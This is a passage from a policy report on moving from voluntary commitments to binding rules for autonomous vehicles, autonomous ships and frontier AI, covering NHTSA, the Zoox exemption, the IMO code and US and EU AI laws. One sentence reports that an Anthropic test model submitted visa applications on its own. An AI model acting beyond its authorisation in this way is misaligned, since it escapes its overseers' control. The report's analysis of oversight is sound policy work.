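In 2025 NHTSA announced three more sets of changes, covering gear selection, windscreen defrosting and wiping, and lamps (NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Advances AV Framework*). In June 2026 it proposed to let robotaxis operate without brake pedals, and the proposal was still pending at the end of July.

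Existing standards have also held back simpler inventions. Carmakers in Europe have been able to replace side mirrors with cameras and screens since 2016. In the United States, a standard written for mirrors still kept these camera systems off the market six years later, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022). Blind-spot alerts spread quickly because they did not replace anything that a standard required.

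These standards were not premature when NHTSA wrote them, because every car then needed a brake that a person could operate. They became burdensome because they specified equipment that later vehicles did not need, and because NHTSA revises standards slowly. In the calculation above, they had a large R. A requirement to review each standard every few years, as one of the 2026 bills proposes, would reduce R.

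### The Zoox exemption

A company whose vehicle cannot meet an old standard can ask for an exemption. Amazon's subsidiary Zoox makes a robotaxi with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel or pedals. In July 2022, Zoox claimed that the vehicle met every federal standard. NHTSA investigated and in December 2024 reported several apparent violations, according to Stocktwits' *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road* (2025).

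NHTSA granted Zoox a first exemption in August 2025, for research and demonstration only (Husch Blackwell, *NHTSA Grants First-Ever U.S. Exemption for Purpose-Built Robotaxi Fleet*, 2025). Just Auto reported that the agency closed the investigation and made Zoox remove or cover its claims of full compliance. Zoox could offer free rides but needed another exemption to charge for them. NHTSA (2026) published Zoox's application for that exemption for comment in March and approved it at the end of July.

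The new exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, rear visibility, lamps and windscreen wipers, and lasts until 31 July 2028. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year but must still meet state requirements for paid rides, according to Smart Cities Dive. Amazon hopes to eventually build up to 10,000 a year.

Four years passed between Zoox's claim of compliance and the approval for paid service. The old standards probably caused only part of that delay, because Zoox did not start offering free public rides until 2025. The 2,500-vehicle limit may matter more from now on. The exemption law sets this limit, so NHTSA cannot raise it even if the vehicles perform well.

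The other conditions are more flexible and work rather like Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit. NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations" that can expand as the technology matures (NHTSA, 2026). According to Aletihad (2026), Zoox must file extra reports on crashes and inappropriate stops, and NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems.

Zoox faces these conditions because its vehicle has no manual controls. An operator whose robotaxis have steering wheels and meet existing standards needs no exemption, so it avoids these conditions however many cars it runs. The strictest federal oversight therefore depends more on a vehicle's equipment than on the risk it poses.

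### What became of the Level 3 cars

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, is the clearest case of a rule written for a product that hardly existed. When Owens wrote in mid-2025, US sales of Level 3 cars were only beginning. Within a year, Mercedes-Benz and BMW were dropping Level 3 automation from their new models.

The Regulation may have held the product back at first, since a car limited to 60 km/h is of little use on an open motorway. That does not explain the later years, because neither company's system reached the higher limit that applied from 2023. Price, engineering limits or both must have mattered more, and the driver still had to be ready to take over.

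This early rule probably did little damage, because under type approval it gave companies permission to sell a product but didn't require anyone to buy it. The main losses were the time of the officials and engineers who wrote it, and perhaps some investment in a product with few buyers.

### Harm, conflicting laws and lost trust

The most obvious downside of a late rule is the harm it would have prevented. NHTSA's estimate for its braking standard implies that the proposed two-year postponement could lead to about 700 more deaths. The toll would be lower if carmakers improved their brakes anyway, or if they could not have met the standard on time, as NHTSA's preliminary tests suggest.

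Tesla's Autopilot is harder to assess. An early rule on driver monitoring might have prevented some of the fatal crashes before the 2023 recall, but nobody knows how many because the effectiveness of the recall's stronger warnings hasn't been shown.

Keeping a safe vehicle off the road also causes crashes. At the rates Teoh and colleagues found, about 120 more injury crashes would occur if a needless rule stopped Waymo from driving 100 million miles and people drove those miles instead. That estimate applies only to a company with Waymo's record.

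Owens identifies two further drawbacks of federal delay. One is the patchwork of state rules, written by authorities that mostly have less expertise than NHTSA. This is a real problem, but state rules have not driven developers away. California has some of the strictest rules, yet in June 2025, 30 companies had permits to test there with a human operator, 6 had permits to test without one, and 3 had permits for commercial service. Owens wants a national framework but calls California's staged permits a helpful start.

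The other cost is lost trust. Without common requirements, the public cannot easily tell a careful developer from a careless one, so one company's accident can reduce trust in all of them. Owens argues that known standards would give people more confidence. This is plausible, and the Tempe crash did make it harder to defend a bill that the whole industry wanted. But Owens offers no measurements of public trust before and after a rule, and a weak standard could also make people more confident in the vehicles than they should be.

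Owens also warned that developers might move their investment to countries with clearer rules once the UN finished its regulation. The UN finished it a year later, but whether developers will move their investment is still unknown.

### The argument between restraint and earlier duties

*Paving the Way for Autonomous Vehicles* (Loyola, 2025), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues for "permissionless" innovation, in which companies can try new products without asking first. More than 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and Loyola attributes 94% of crashes to human error. If automation could prevent most of those deaths, a rule that delayed it would result in many avoidable deaths.

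The 94% figure shows how often people make mistakes. It doesn't show how many crashes a machine would avoid, because a machine can make mistakes that few people would, such as pulling over with a pedestrian trapped underneath. Loyola does not oppose every duty, and the report recommends strong privacy protections and a protected right to drive and repair one's own car.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center makes a more practical case for restraint. NHTSA first asked for comments on safety standards for electric vehicles in 1991 and did not issue one until 2010. Software changes much faster, so a detailed standard could be obsolete by the time it is issued, or could freeze the technology at an early stage. In the meantime, NHTSA can order recalls, even before anyone is hurt. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, gives some theoretical support for acting afterwards, with a model in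 which making companies liable for harm often works better than restricting them beforehand.

Supporters of earlier duties reply that officials cannot order a recall for a defect they do not know about. IIHS complains that most companies' crash rates are still unknown because mileage data are missing, according to ABC News. Liability has a similar weakness, since software faults are hard to prove, as German insurers have found.

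A reporting duty would address these complaints without the drawbacks that the GW Regulatory Studies Center describes. The cases for restraint and for early action conflict less than they seem to, because the best evidence for restraint concerns detailed equipment standards, while the best evidence for acting early concerns information.

Owens takes a position between them, proposing that NHTSA remove outdated requirements now and build performance standards over eight to ten years. The standards would start with common situations, such as changing lanes or crossing a junction, in a kind of driving test for automated vehicles. Companies would also share data about rare events so that each could learn from the others. Owens expects most of the safety benefit to come before the rules are final, because manufacturers design for the tests they expect. Most new cars already had electronic stability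 control and rear-view displays by the time NHTSA finished the standards for them.

Automatic braking suggests that it is risky to rely on companies to prepare for a standard before it becomes binding. Cars built after NHTSA proposed its standard still performed poorly in parts of the agency's preliminary tests. Companies may prepare early for requirements that are cheap to meet, but postpone the expensive ones while the rule might still change.

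The sides disagree most about what a company should prove before it carries passengers. Peter Kurdock, general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, objected to the Zoox application because "there really was no data behind the promises". NHTSA nevertheless accepted that the vehicle would be at least as safe overall as one that met every standard, and relied on close monitoring to catch anything it had missed. Zoox could not have produced crash rates for a paid service that had not begun, but it could have published its test results and the record of its free rides, including the number of miles driven, so that outsiders had some way to check NHTSA's judgement.

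## What signals justify the move, and can they be fixed in advance?

Critics could say that Zoox's promises had no data behind them partly because nobody had decided beforehand how much data would be enough. Officials can avoid some of that argument by deciding early what to measure and what result would justify a rule. Seven signals recur in the vehicle record. None has a natural threshold, so any number officials pick will be partly arbitrary, but a number announced before a crash is easier to defend.

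### Seven signals and how to test them

Officials should weight participation in a voluntary scheme by miles driven rather than just count the companies that stay out. If nine small developers join and the one that does most of the driving does not, participation is 90% but the regulator still knows little. A reasonable test is whether, a year after the scheme opens, its members account for most of the miles driven. Participation in NHTSA's self-assessments was too low even by a simple count of companies. Low participation can also mean that a scheme is too demanding, as companies said of AV STEP, so officials should find out why companies stayed out.

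Officials need a second source, such as police reports, insurance claims or bystanders' video, to detect information a company has withheld. They can take a sample of known incidents and check how many the company reported and whether the accounts match. One deliberate omission of an important fact, like Cruise's silence about the dragging, is enough to justify a duty to report, since officials cannot know what else they have missed. But officials could mistake honest errors for concealment. Companies that look hard for their own failures file more corrections, so punishing every correction would discourage them from looking.

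A pattern of failures means that the same cause recurs, so officials should sort incidents by cause. They should then divide each count by the miles driven, or by the number of times the vehicles met the situation, because raw counts rise with the size of the fleet. Raw counts also mislead because people report more incidents of a kind that has been in the news. A fault in one company's vehicles is a case for a recall. The case for a general rule is stronger when several companies share the failure, or when fixes do not hold. NHTSA is now investigating whether fixes have failed to stop Waymo's vehicles from passing school buses.

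Fast growth in public exposure matters more the longer a rule takes to write. If a fleet's mileage doubles every year and a rule takes four years, as NHTSA's planned performance standard may, the fleet will be driving 16 times as far when the rule takes effect. An official might start work on a rule once exposure looks likely to grow tenfold before it could apply. But growth is not evidence of danger, since a company may be expanding because its vehicles are safe. A company that needs investors also has reason to exaggerate its growth forecasts.

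When harm cannot be undone, officials should decide without waiting for cases to accumulate. They should identify the worst outcome that has a credible cause, ask whether a recall, compensation or a shutdown could repair it, and estimate how much warning they would get. Under the waiting calculation, lasting harm can justify action even when it is unlikely. People can abuse this signal by treating every imaginable disaster as credible, so anyone who raises one should describe each step that leads to it. Robotaxis are an intermediate case, because a death is permanent but a state can ground the rest of the fleet within weeks, as California did with Cruise.

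Expert agreement on assessment methods shows whether a rule would work, but not whether it is needed. Officials can test for agreement by giving the same vehicle to several laboratories and comparing their verdicts, which they can later check against crash rates. Methods for comparing crash rates are not settled, since Waymo could pass or fail the same limit depending on the benchmark. Experts sometimes agree on a measure only because it is easy to collect. Experts who work for the industry can also delay a rule by declining to agree.

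Conflicting local rules are a problem when a company cannot satisfy two of them with one vehicle or one procedure. Officials should ask companies to identify such pairs of rules and estimate what each pair costs them. California's permits take far more work than those in Texas, but they don't conflict, because a company can hold both. Companies that want to escape a strict state may call any difference a conflict. Removing local rules before a national one exists would also leave a gap in regulation.

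### Which signals support which rule

Fast growth and irreversible harm make a rule more urgent without showing what it should contain. The remaining signals say more about its form.

| What officials find | Rule it supports | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Companies stay out of voluntary schemes or withhold information | A duty to report | Officials can write it before anyone has defined safe performance |
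| The same failures return, and companies' fixes do not hold | A duty to run a safety process | Inspectors can act on weak procedures before the next failure |
| Independent testers agree, and their results predict safety | A performance standard | Companies can tell whether they comply, and are free to choose the means |
| Local rules contradict each other | A national rule on the same subject | One vehicle or procedure can then satisfy the law everywhere |
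| Possible harm cannot be undone, and exposure is growing fast | Permission before wider use | Officials can stop an expansion before the harm occurs |

A regulator that sets a performance standard when it lacks good information will be guessing at the limit. If the problem is weak processes, a reporting duty alone will give the regulator a fuller record of failures but no way to prevent them. By this measure, NHTSA has worked in roughly the right order since 2021, with crash reports first and a performance standard once there was some data to test it against. It has skipped the process duty in between, perhaps because it lacks the power to impose one.

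Process duties also have weaknesses. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, drew on case studies from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and found that such duties can be effective but involve regulators much more closely in a company's work, because officials have to step in at several stages of production and nobody agrees exactly what "good management" is. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, judged the results too modest and unreliable to make such strategies the mainstay of environmental protection. A process duty is therefore most useful while measurement is unsettled, and officials should expect to add performance standards as methods improve.

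### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the best-known theory of escalation in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They wanted to end a long dispute over whether companies obey the law because of punishment or persuasion, and proposed that regulators start with persuasion and escalate when it fails. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) describes two versions of the resulting "pyramid". For a single company, the regulator starts with persuasion, then moves to warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and finally loss of the licence. For a whole industry, government starts with self-regulation, then moves to enforced self-regulation, in which companies write their own rules and the state enforces them. If that fails too, government imposes ordinary legal rules, first with discretionary punishment and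 then with automatic punishment.

The upper levels are supposed to influence companies even when regulators do not use them. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation*, an online summary of the theory, says that signalling the capacity to escalate encourages companies to cooperate at the base. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review responsive regulation transcending the deregulation debate* (2020) points out that the regulator must also be willing to use its most severe powers. NHTSA gave up such a signal in 2017, when it dropped the idea of mandatory safety assessments. The theory would predict the poor response that followed, but the vagueness of the assessments could also explain it.

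Critics say that climbing step by step is unsuitable when the risk is catastrophic, since there may be no second chance to escalate. Baldwin and Black collect several more objections:

- Regulators may deal with a company too seldom to respond to its behaviour, and competition or an industry's culture may influence it more than they do.
- Fines may be too small to deter anyone, while the top sanction may be too severe to use, such as revoking a major utility's licence.
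- When several regulators share responsibility, a company may get mixed messages about what they want.
- Harsh penalties can damage the relationship that persuasion depends on, which makes it hard to come back down.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung also objects in principle that the pyramid ties punishment to cooperation instead of to the seriousness of the breach. A company that causes widespread harm but cooperates may be treated more gently than one that commits a minor breach and resists. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, notes that regulators have found gradual escalation hard to carry out, and suggests that practitioners like the pyramid partly because it endorses their professional autonomy.

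Some regulators have inverted the pyramid by starting strict and relaxing later. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes officials enforcing new energy-efficiency requirements who became more flexible once they knew the companies and their plans for complying. NHTSA's conditions for Zoox similarly start tight and loosen as the vehicles demonstrate good performance. Starting strict answers the objection about catastrophic risk better than the original pyramid does, but it burdens companies that would have behaved well anyway.

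In both versions, a regulator needs information to tell when self-regulation has failed and escalate in response. Baldwin and Black list missing information among the reasons agencies stay at the bottom of the pyramid. A duty to report therefore belongs at the bottom, alongside the voluntary measures.

### The code for autonomous ships

Ayres and Braithwaite let regulators judge when to escalate. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has instead set a timetable for escalation. In May 2026 its Maritime Safety Committee adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled ships, the MASS Code. The code took effect on 1 July as a non-mandatory instrument for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more.

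According to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), member states can test the voluntary code for autonomous ships while the organisation prepares a mandatory one. Work on the mandatory text is scheduled for 2028. The IMO expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. The voluntary code aims for the level of safety expected of a conventional ship and keeps the master responsible for the vessel at all times, even when the master is ashore. Ships that use it must still comply with SOLAS, the binding treaty on safety at sea.

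These dates have already moved. The first road map, in IMO's *Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 105), 20-29 April 2022* (2022), scheduled the voluntary code for the second half of 2024 and the mandatory code to enter into force on 1 January 2028. The working group chose 2028 "despite the short period for gaining experience", according to the International Hydrographic Organization's *Monthly Brief* (2022). In May 2024 the committee postponed the voluntary code to May 2025 and the mandatory code to 2032, according to IMO's *Maritime Safety Committee* (2024). That December it postponed the voluntary code by another year, according to MarineLink's *MSC 109 Advances Autonomous Ship Code*.

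The last delay shortened the time for learning. The May 2024 plan allowed more than two and a half years between the voluntary code and the start of 2028. The gap is now little more than a year and a half.

The IMO calls this interval an "experience-building phase". The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) says the phase should let countries submit data on how the code is working, and let the IMO analyse the data and identify amendments that the evidence supports. In early December 2026 the IMO had still not agreed how to do this. Its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* says the working group ran out of time in May to discuss a framework. The committee left the framework, the design of a reporting template and the specification of a data repository to its next meeting, on 14 to 18 December.

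Japan had proposed a standard feedback form, and One Sea, an industry association, had asked for strict timelines. Shahbakhsh (2026), in *IMO's Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)*, warns that most of the evidence could come from "narrow, promotional trials" in controlled conditions. Shahbakhsh calls for reports on near misses and failed transfers of control that record where the ship was, how it was operating and who was in charge. Without such reports, the IMO might have evidence only that autonomous ships work on routes chosen by their developers.

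An earlier experience-building phase shows how such a plan can go wrong. The Ballast Water Management Convention aims to stop ships from carrying invasive species in the water they take on for stability. When it came into force in 2017, the IMO began a phase of data gathering, analysis and review, due to produce a package of amendments in autumn 2022, according to BIMCO (2021), a shipowners' association. The IMO encouraged governments to send data, but three and a half years later only four had done so, and the biological samples covered 134 ships.

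These figures come from *Proposal to extend the experience-building phase (EBP)* (2021), in which the International Chamber of Shipping (ICS) and four other shipping bodies, BIMCO, IACS, INTERTANKO and INTERCARGO, asked for at least two more years. They blamed part of the shortage on the pandemic, which had reduced inspections. While the phase lasts, shipowners also have some protection from penalties if their ships fail the discharge standard despite using approved equipment. ICS now expects the phase to end in autumn 2028, six years after the original date.

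Shipowners therefore gained from a delay that missing data helped to justify. They may not have caused the shortage, since the IMO was relying on governments for most of the reports. But those with the most operational experience had little reason to help finish on time. The ship code could have the same problem, because a shortage of reports in 2028 would be a respectable reason to postpone the mandatory version.

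Several delegations already think the timetable is unrealistic and have suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious. It kept the 2030 target for adoption but accepted that it might have to reconsider. Because the timetable is published, somebody at least has to propose and defend any postponement. Countries that use the voluntary code could make the dates more reliable by agreeing to report on every ship operating under it, including the failures.

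### Review clauses, sunset clauses and triggers

A target date is one way to commit to a later decision. The alternatives differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts.

| Tool | Result if nobody acts | How people can game or ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Target date for a binding rule | The guidance stays voluntary | Postpone the date, or supply too little data to draft the rule |
| Review clause | The existing arrangement continues | Hold the review late, or publish it and change nothing |
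| Sunset clause | The rule expires | Block renewal of a useful rule, or renew a useless one without examining it |
| Numerical trigger | The new duty begins | Stay just below the number, or change how to count |

A review clause is the easiest to agree on because it commits nobody to a result. Baldwin and Black note that British governments have required departments since 2001 to review major regulations within three years of putting them into effect. Germany's review of its 2017 law came before anyone had registered a Level 3 car there. A date alone cannot prevent this, so the clause should also specify what data the reviewers need and who must supply it. It could also require the minister to publicly accept or reject each recommendation by a deadline.

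Sunset clauses suit rules that may prove unnecessary, because they limit how long a mistake can last. They are riskier for protections that people will still need, since opponents can end them by blocking a renewal vote. NHTSA's crash reporting is similarly vulnerable because it needs new clearance every three years. Frequent renewal can also become a formality. When Congress could not agree on a new transport law in September 2026, it extended the old one for a few weeks.

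Numerical triggers leave regulators the least discretion. American banking law specifies what the federal deposit insurer should do when a bank's capital falls to particular levels. Supervisors don't have to decide each time whether to act, so it is harder for a bank to talk them out of it. The trigger still depends on accurate accounts, and a bank can delay it by overvaluing its loans.

For vehicles, a set number of serious incidents would be a poor trigger because the count rises as a fleet grows, even if the fleet is no less safe. Suppose a new duty began whenever a fleet had three serious incidents in a year. A fleet that averaged one a year would reach three in about 8% of years by chance, assuming the incidents were independent. If it grew to four times the size and was exactly as safe per mile, it would reach three in about 76% of years. The trigger would also give every company a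 reason to describe its third incident as something less serious.

A crash rate per million miles accounts for growth in driving, but it requires mileage reports and enough driving to distinguish a bad fleet from an unlucky one. Total distance driven is a better trigger for the first duties because it is harder to dispute than blame for a crash. A regulator could announce that any company whose vehicles drive at least a million miles a year without a human driver must report its mileage and crashes, and that above a higher threshold it must also submit a safety case. Companies might divide a fleet among subsidiaries to stay below a threshold, so the rule should count vehicles under common control together.

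Regulators will sometimes have good reason to override a trigger, for instance if a new technology makes the chosen number meaningless. The law can allow for that by letting the duty begin automatically unless the regulator suspends it for a fixed period and publishes its reasons. A company that wants a delay then has to persuade the regulator to suspend the duty, rather than just to wait, as it could under a review clause or a target date.

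## Where does frontier AI stand between voluntary commitments and law?

In December 2026, the main binding rules on American frontier developers came from US states and the European Union. The US federal government relied on voluntary agreements, though it had also used its existing export powers to restrict two models. Congress was considering bills that would turn much of what was voluntary into law and, in return, override state rules.

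### Promises from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). They agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to share information about risks, and to guard against cyberattacks and disloyal insiders. The Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* said that an executive order would follow and that the administration would pursue bipartisan legislation.

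President Biden signed the order later that year. It required developers of powerful models to test them and share the results with the government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress never passed the legislation. The federal government has moved from voluntary commitments to a binding duty and back, because a president can easily cancel a predecessor's executive order.

The next set of promises came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. CSIS, a Washington research organisation, compares nine frontier AI policies in *Toward a Federal Framework* and counts 20 leading companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework that explains which severe risks the company looks for in its models and how it will reduce them.

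A company can change a framework it wrote for itself. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. Marchant concedes that soft law is weakest where compliance hurts profits, which applies here because a company that pauses alone loses ground to competitors that continue.

Testing agreements with the government have lasted longer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, examines models for national security risks before their public release. By June 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to CSIS, but no law required developers to sign one.

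### The executive order of June 2026

The Trump administration came close to requiring such tests. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. The president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, then said the administration was considering an order that would allow the release of such models only "after they've been proven safe", but the order Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker.

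Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* describes an order under which officials use a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether the result makes it a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the two sides choose together. This is partly meant to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early. The order says that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence or clearance.

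The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at helping people make biological weapons but ordinary at hacking would not qualify. Developers also cannot determine the threshold on their own.

The agencies had until 1 August to write the detailed framework. The White House announced that they had finished on time, but it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August more than ten companies sent representatives to the White House to review it. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reported that attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the framework may not have been quite final.

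More than a month later, the government had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders could not tell which companies had agreed to take part, what officials were testing for, or what they would do about a bad result. With NHTSA's vehicle self-assessments, anyone could at least count how many developers had published one. Keeping the framework secret may protect details useful to attackers, but it also prevents anyone outside the government and the companies from judging whether the framework works.

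The framework also leaves out open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. At the August meeting, administration advisers told the companies that they would not test these models for now. Testing before release is arguably more valuable for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can switch off a closed model but cannot retrieve weights that people have copied. The exemption does less harm while open models are less capable than the best closed ones.

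### Binding restrictions behind a voluntary framework

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a binding power against Anthropic, an export control directive that barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using Mythos and a second model, Fable. 高 reported that Anthropic had to take both offline. Later in June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved some of those users individually.

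Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the result a "soft compliance system". In Ji's view, companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. If so, participation in the framework may be high because companies know the government can take harsher measures, as Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid predicts.

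The pyramid also requires companies to know what will move them up a level, and under this arrangement they do not. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask how it evaluated models and what had justified the restrictions on Anthropic. They argued that companies needed clear, public rules instead of changing instructions. An export directive can stop a dangerous release quickly, but a developer cannot design a model to meet criteria it cannot see.

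### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a further agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft had signed the 2023 commitments but did not sign this one.

In the accord, the companies promised internal controls on their models, an independent external auditor to check the controls, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) pointed out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised it before. The accord adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, which leaves open the possibility that it will become a first draft of binding rules.

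Trump called the safety accord between the White House and major AI developers "morally binding". The White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

In October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told AI companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour by their products. The instruction came after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). The task force's leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

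The wording is stern, but the task force discussed no new laws or rules when it formally met on 15 October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It also announced no power to compel reports, such as the power NHTSA used to issue its crash-reporting order. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. The task force gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

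The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies and agreed some:

| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls |
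| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The controls are meant to stop models from entering digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The accord now has two of the strengths of the carmakers' braking pledge, named companies and fixed dates, but it lacks the third, a measure of the result. Each company would keep its promise in full if it hired an auditor by New Year's Eve, but Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditor to finish. Companies also set their own "minimum" standards, which may differ.

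### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have approved frontier AI laws since a more ambitious bill failed in California. That bill, S.B. 1047, would have placed duties on developers, computing providers and auditors, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry. A year later he signed S.B. 53, a lighter bill by the same senator. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois approved S.B. 315 in 2026.

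All three require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks and to publish a safety framework, which they may redact to protect commercial secrets. The American bills that CSIS compared set their thresholds for harm at more than 50 to 100 deaths or about $1 billion in damage. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control over a model. The bills would not cover a chatbot that gave one person dangerous medical advice.

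California's S.B. 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

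The law also penalises a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which makes commitments the developer wrote for itself enforceable. The developer may still drop a commitment if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Unlike California's, it does not protect whistleblowers. Employees are often the first to know that a company has ignored its framework, so this omission could make the law's other duties harder to enforce.

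The states differ most on outside evaluation. Legislators included it in early versions of the New York bill and in a July 2025 version of California's, then removed it from both. The final laws in those states only require developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois requires the evaluation itself, so its law goes furthest in addressing the main weakness of company frameworks, which is that companies judge their own compliance with rules they wrote.

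CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. The laws that passed are therefore probably cheap for the leading developers to follow, and they do more to stop companies from falling below existing practice than to improve it.

A class action against OpenAI in San Francisco, over one of the 2026 hacking incidents, already cites S.B. 53. The plaintiffs allege a breach of California's computer fraud law and use the frontier AI law to argue that a company cannot defend itself by saying the model acted autonomously, Duball reported. Their claim therefore depends mainly on an older, general statute, much as the first responses to vehicle crashes relied on existing powers.

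The federal government has tried to stop state laws of this kind. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on them but dropped it. That December Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and proposed limiting federal funds for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch federal law that would override those laws.

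### The European Union's general-purpose model rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates more models and more kinds of harm. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate smaller models. Besides weapons and cyberattacks, the rules cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

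The EU AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. As adopted, the Act allowed the European Commission to impose fines from August 2026 of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

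A Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties it interprets are binding, so a company that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it meets them. Germany's rules for driverless vehicles similarly combine law and guidance. The Code ties reporting deadlines to the severity of an incident, as California does. The Act does not require third-party evaluations, which CSIS describes as controversial in Europe too.

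### Which duties began as company practice

| Duty | Earlier voluntary version | In law by December 2026 | Under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Required in the three states' laws and covered by the EU Code | Required, with federal minimum contents |
| Protect model weights and systems | White House commitments, 2023 | Required in the three states' laws and covered by the EU Code | Part of the framework |
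| Use outside testers or auditors | White House commitments, 2023; accord, 2026 | Required in Illinois, optional in California and New York | Yearly audit, plus continuous assessment of the largest developers |
| Report serious incidents | Information-sharing promised in 2023 | Required in California and New York, and covered by the EU Code | Required |
| Stop a dangerous model | Companies' own promises to pause | No shutdown duty in the three states' laws | Temporary federal orders |

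The first two duties have moved furthest into law, and a company can perform both without letting anyone else decide whether its model is safe. Legislators have resisted or weakened the duties that would give outsiders a role in that decision.

Developers also helped to write the rules. In 2025 Anthropic published a proposed transparency framework and recommended it to legislators while they were considering the state bills. It contained the same four core elements as the laws: a framework, its publication, risk assessment and mitigation. It left out security measures for model weights, which CSIS found surprising because the weights are so valuable. Companies know best what is practical, but they may recommend requiring only what they already do.

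### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act of July 2026. It followed a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes a bill with three tiers of duties, each adding to the one below.

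| Tier | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
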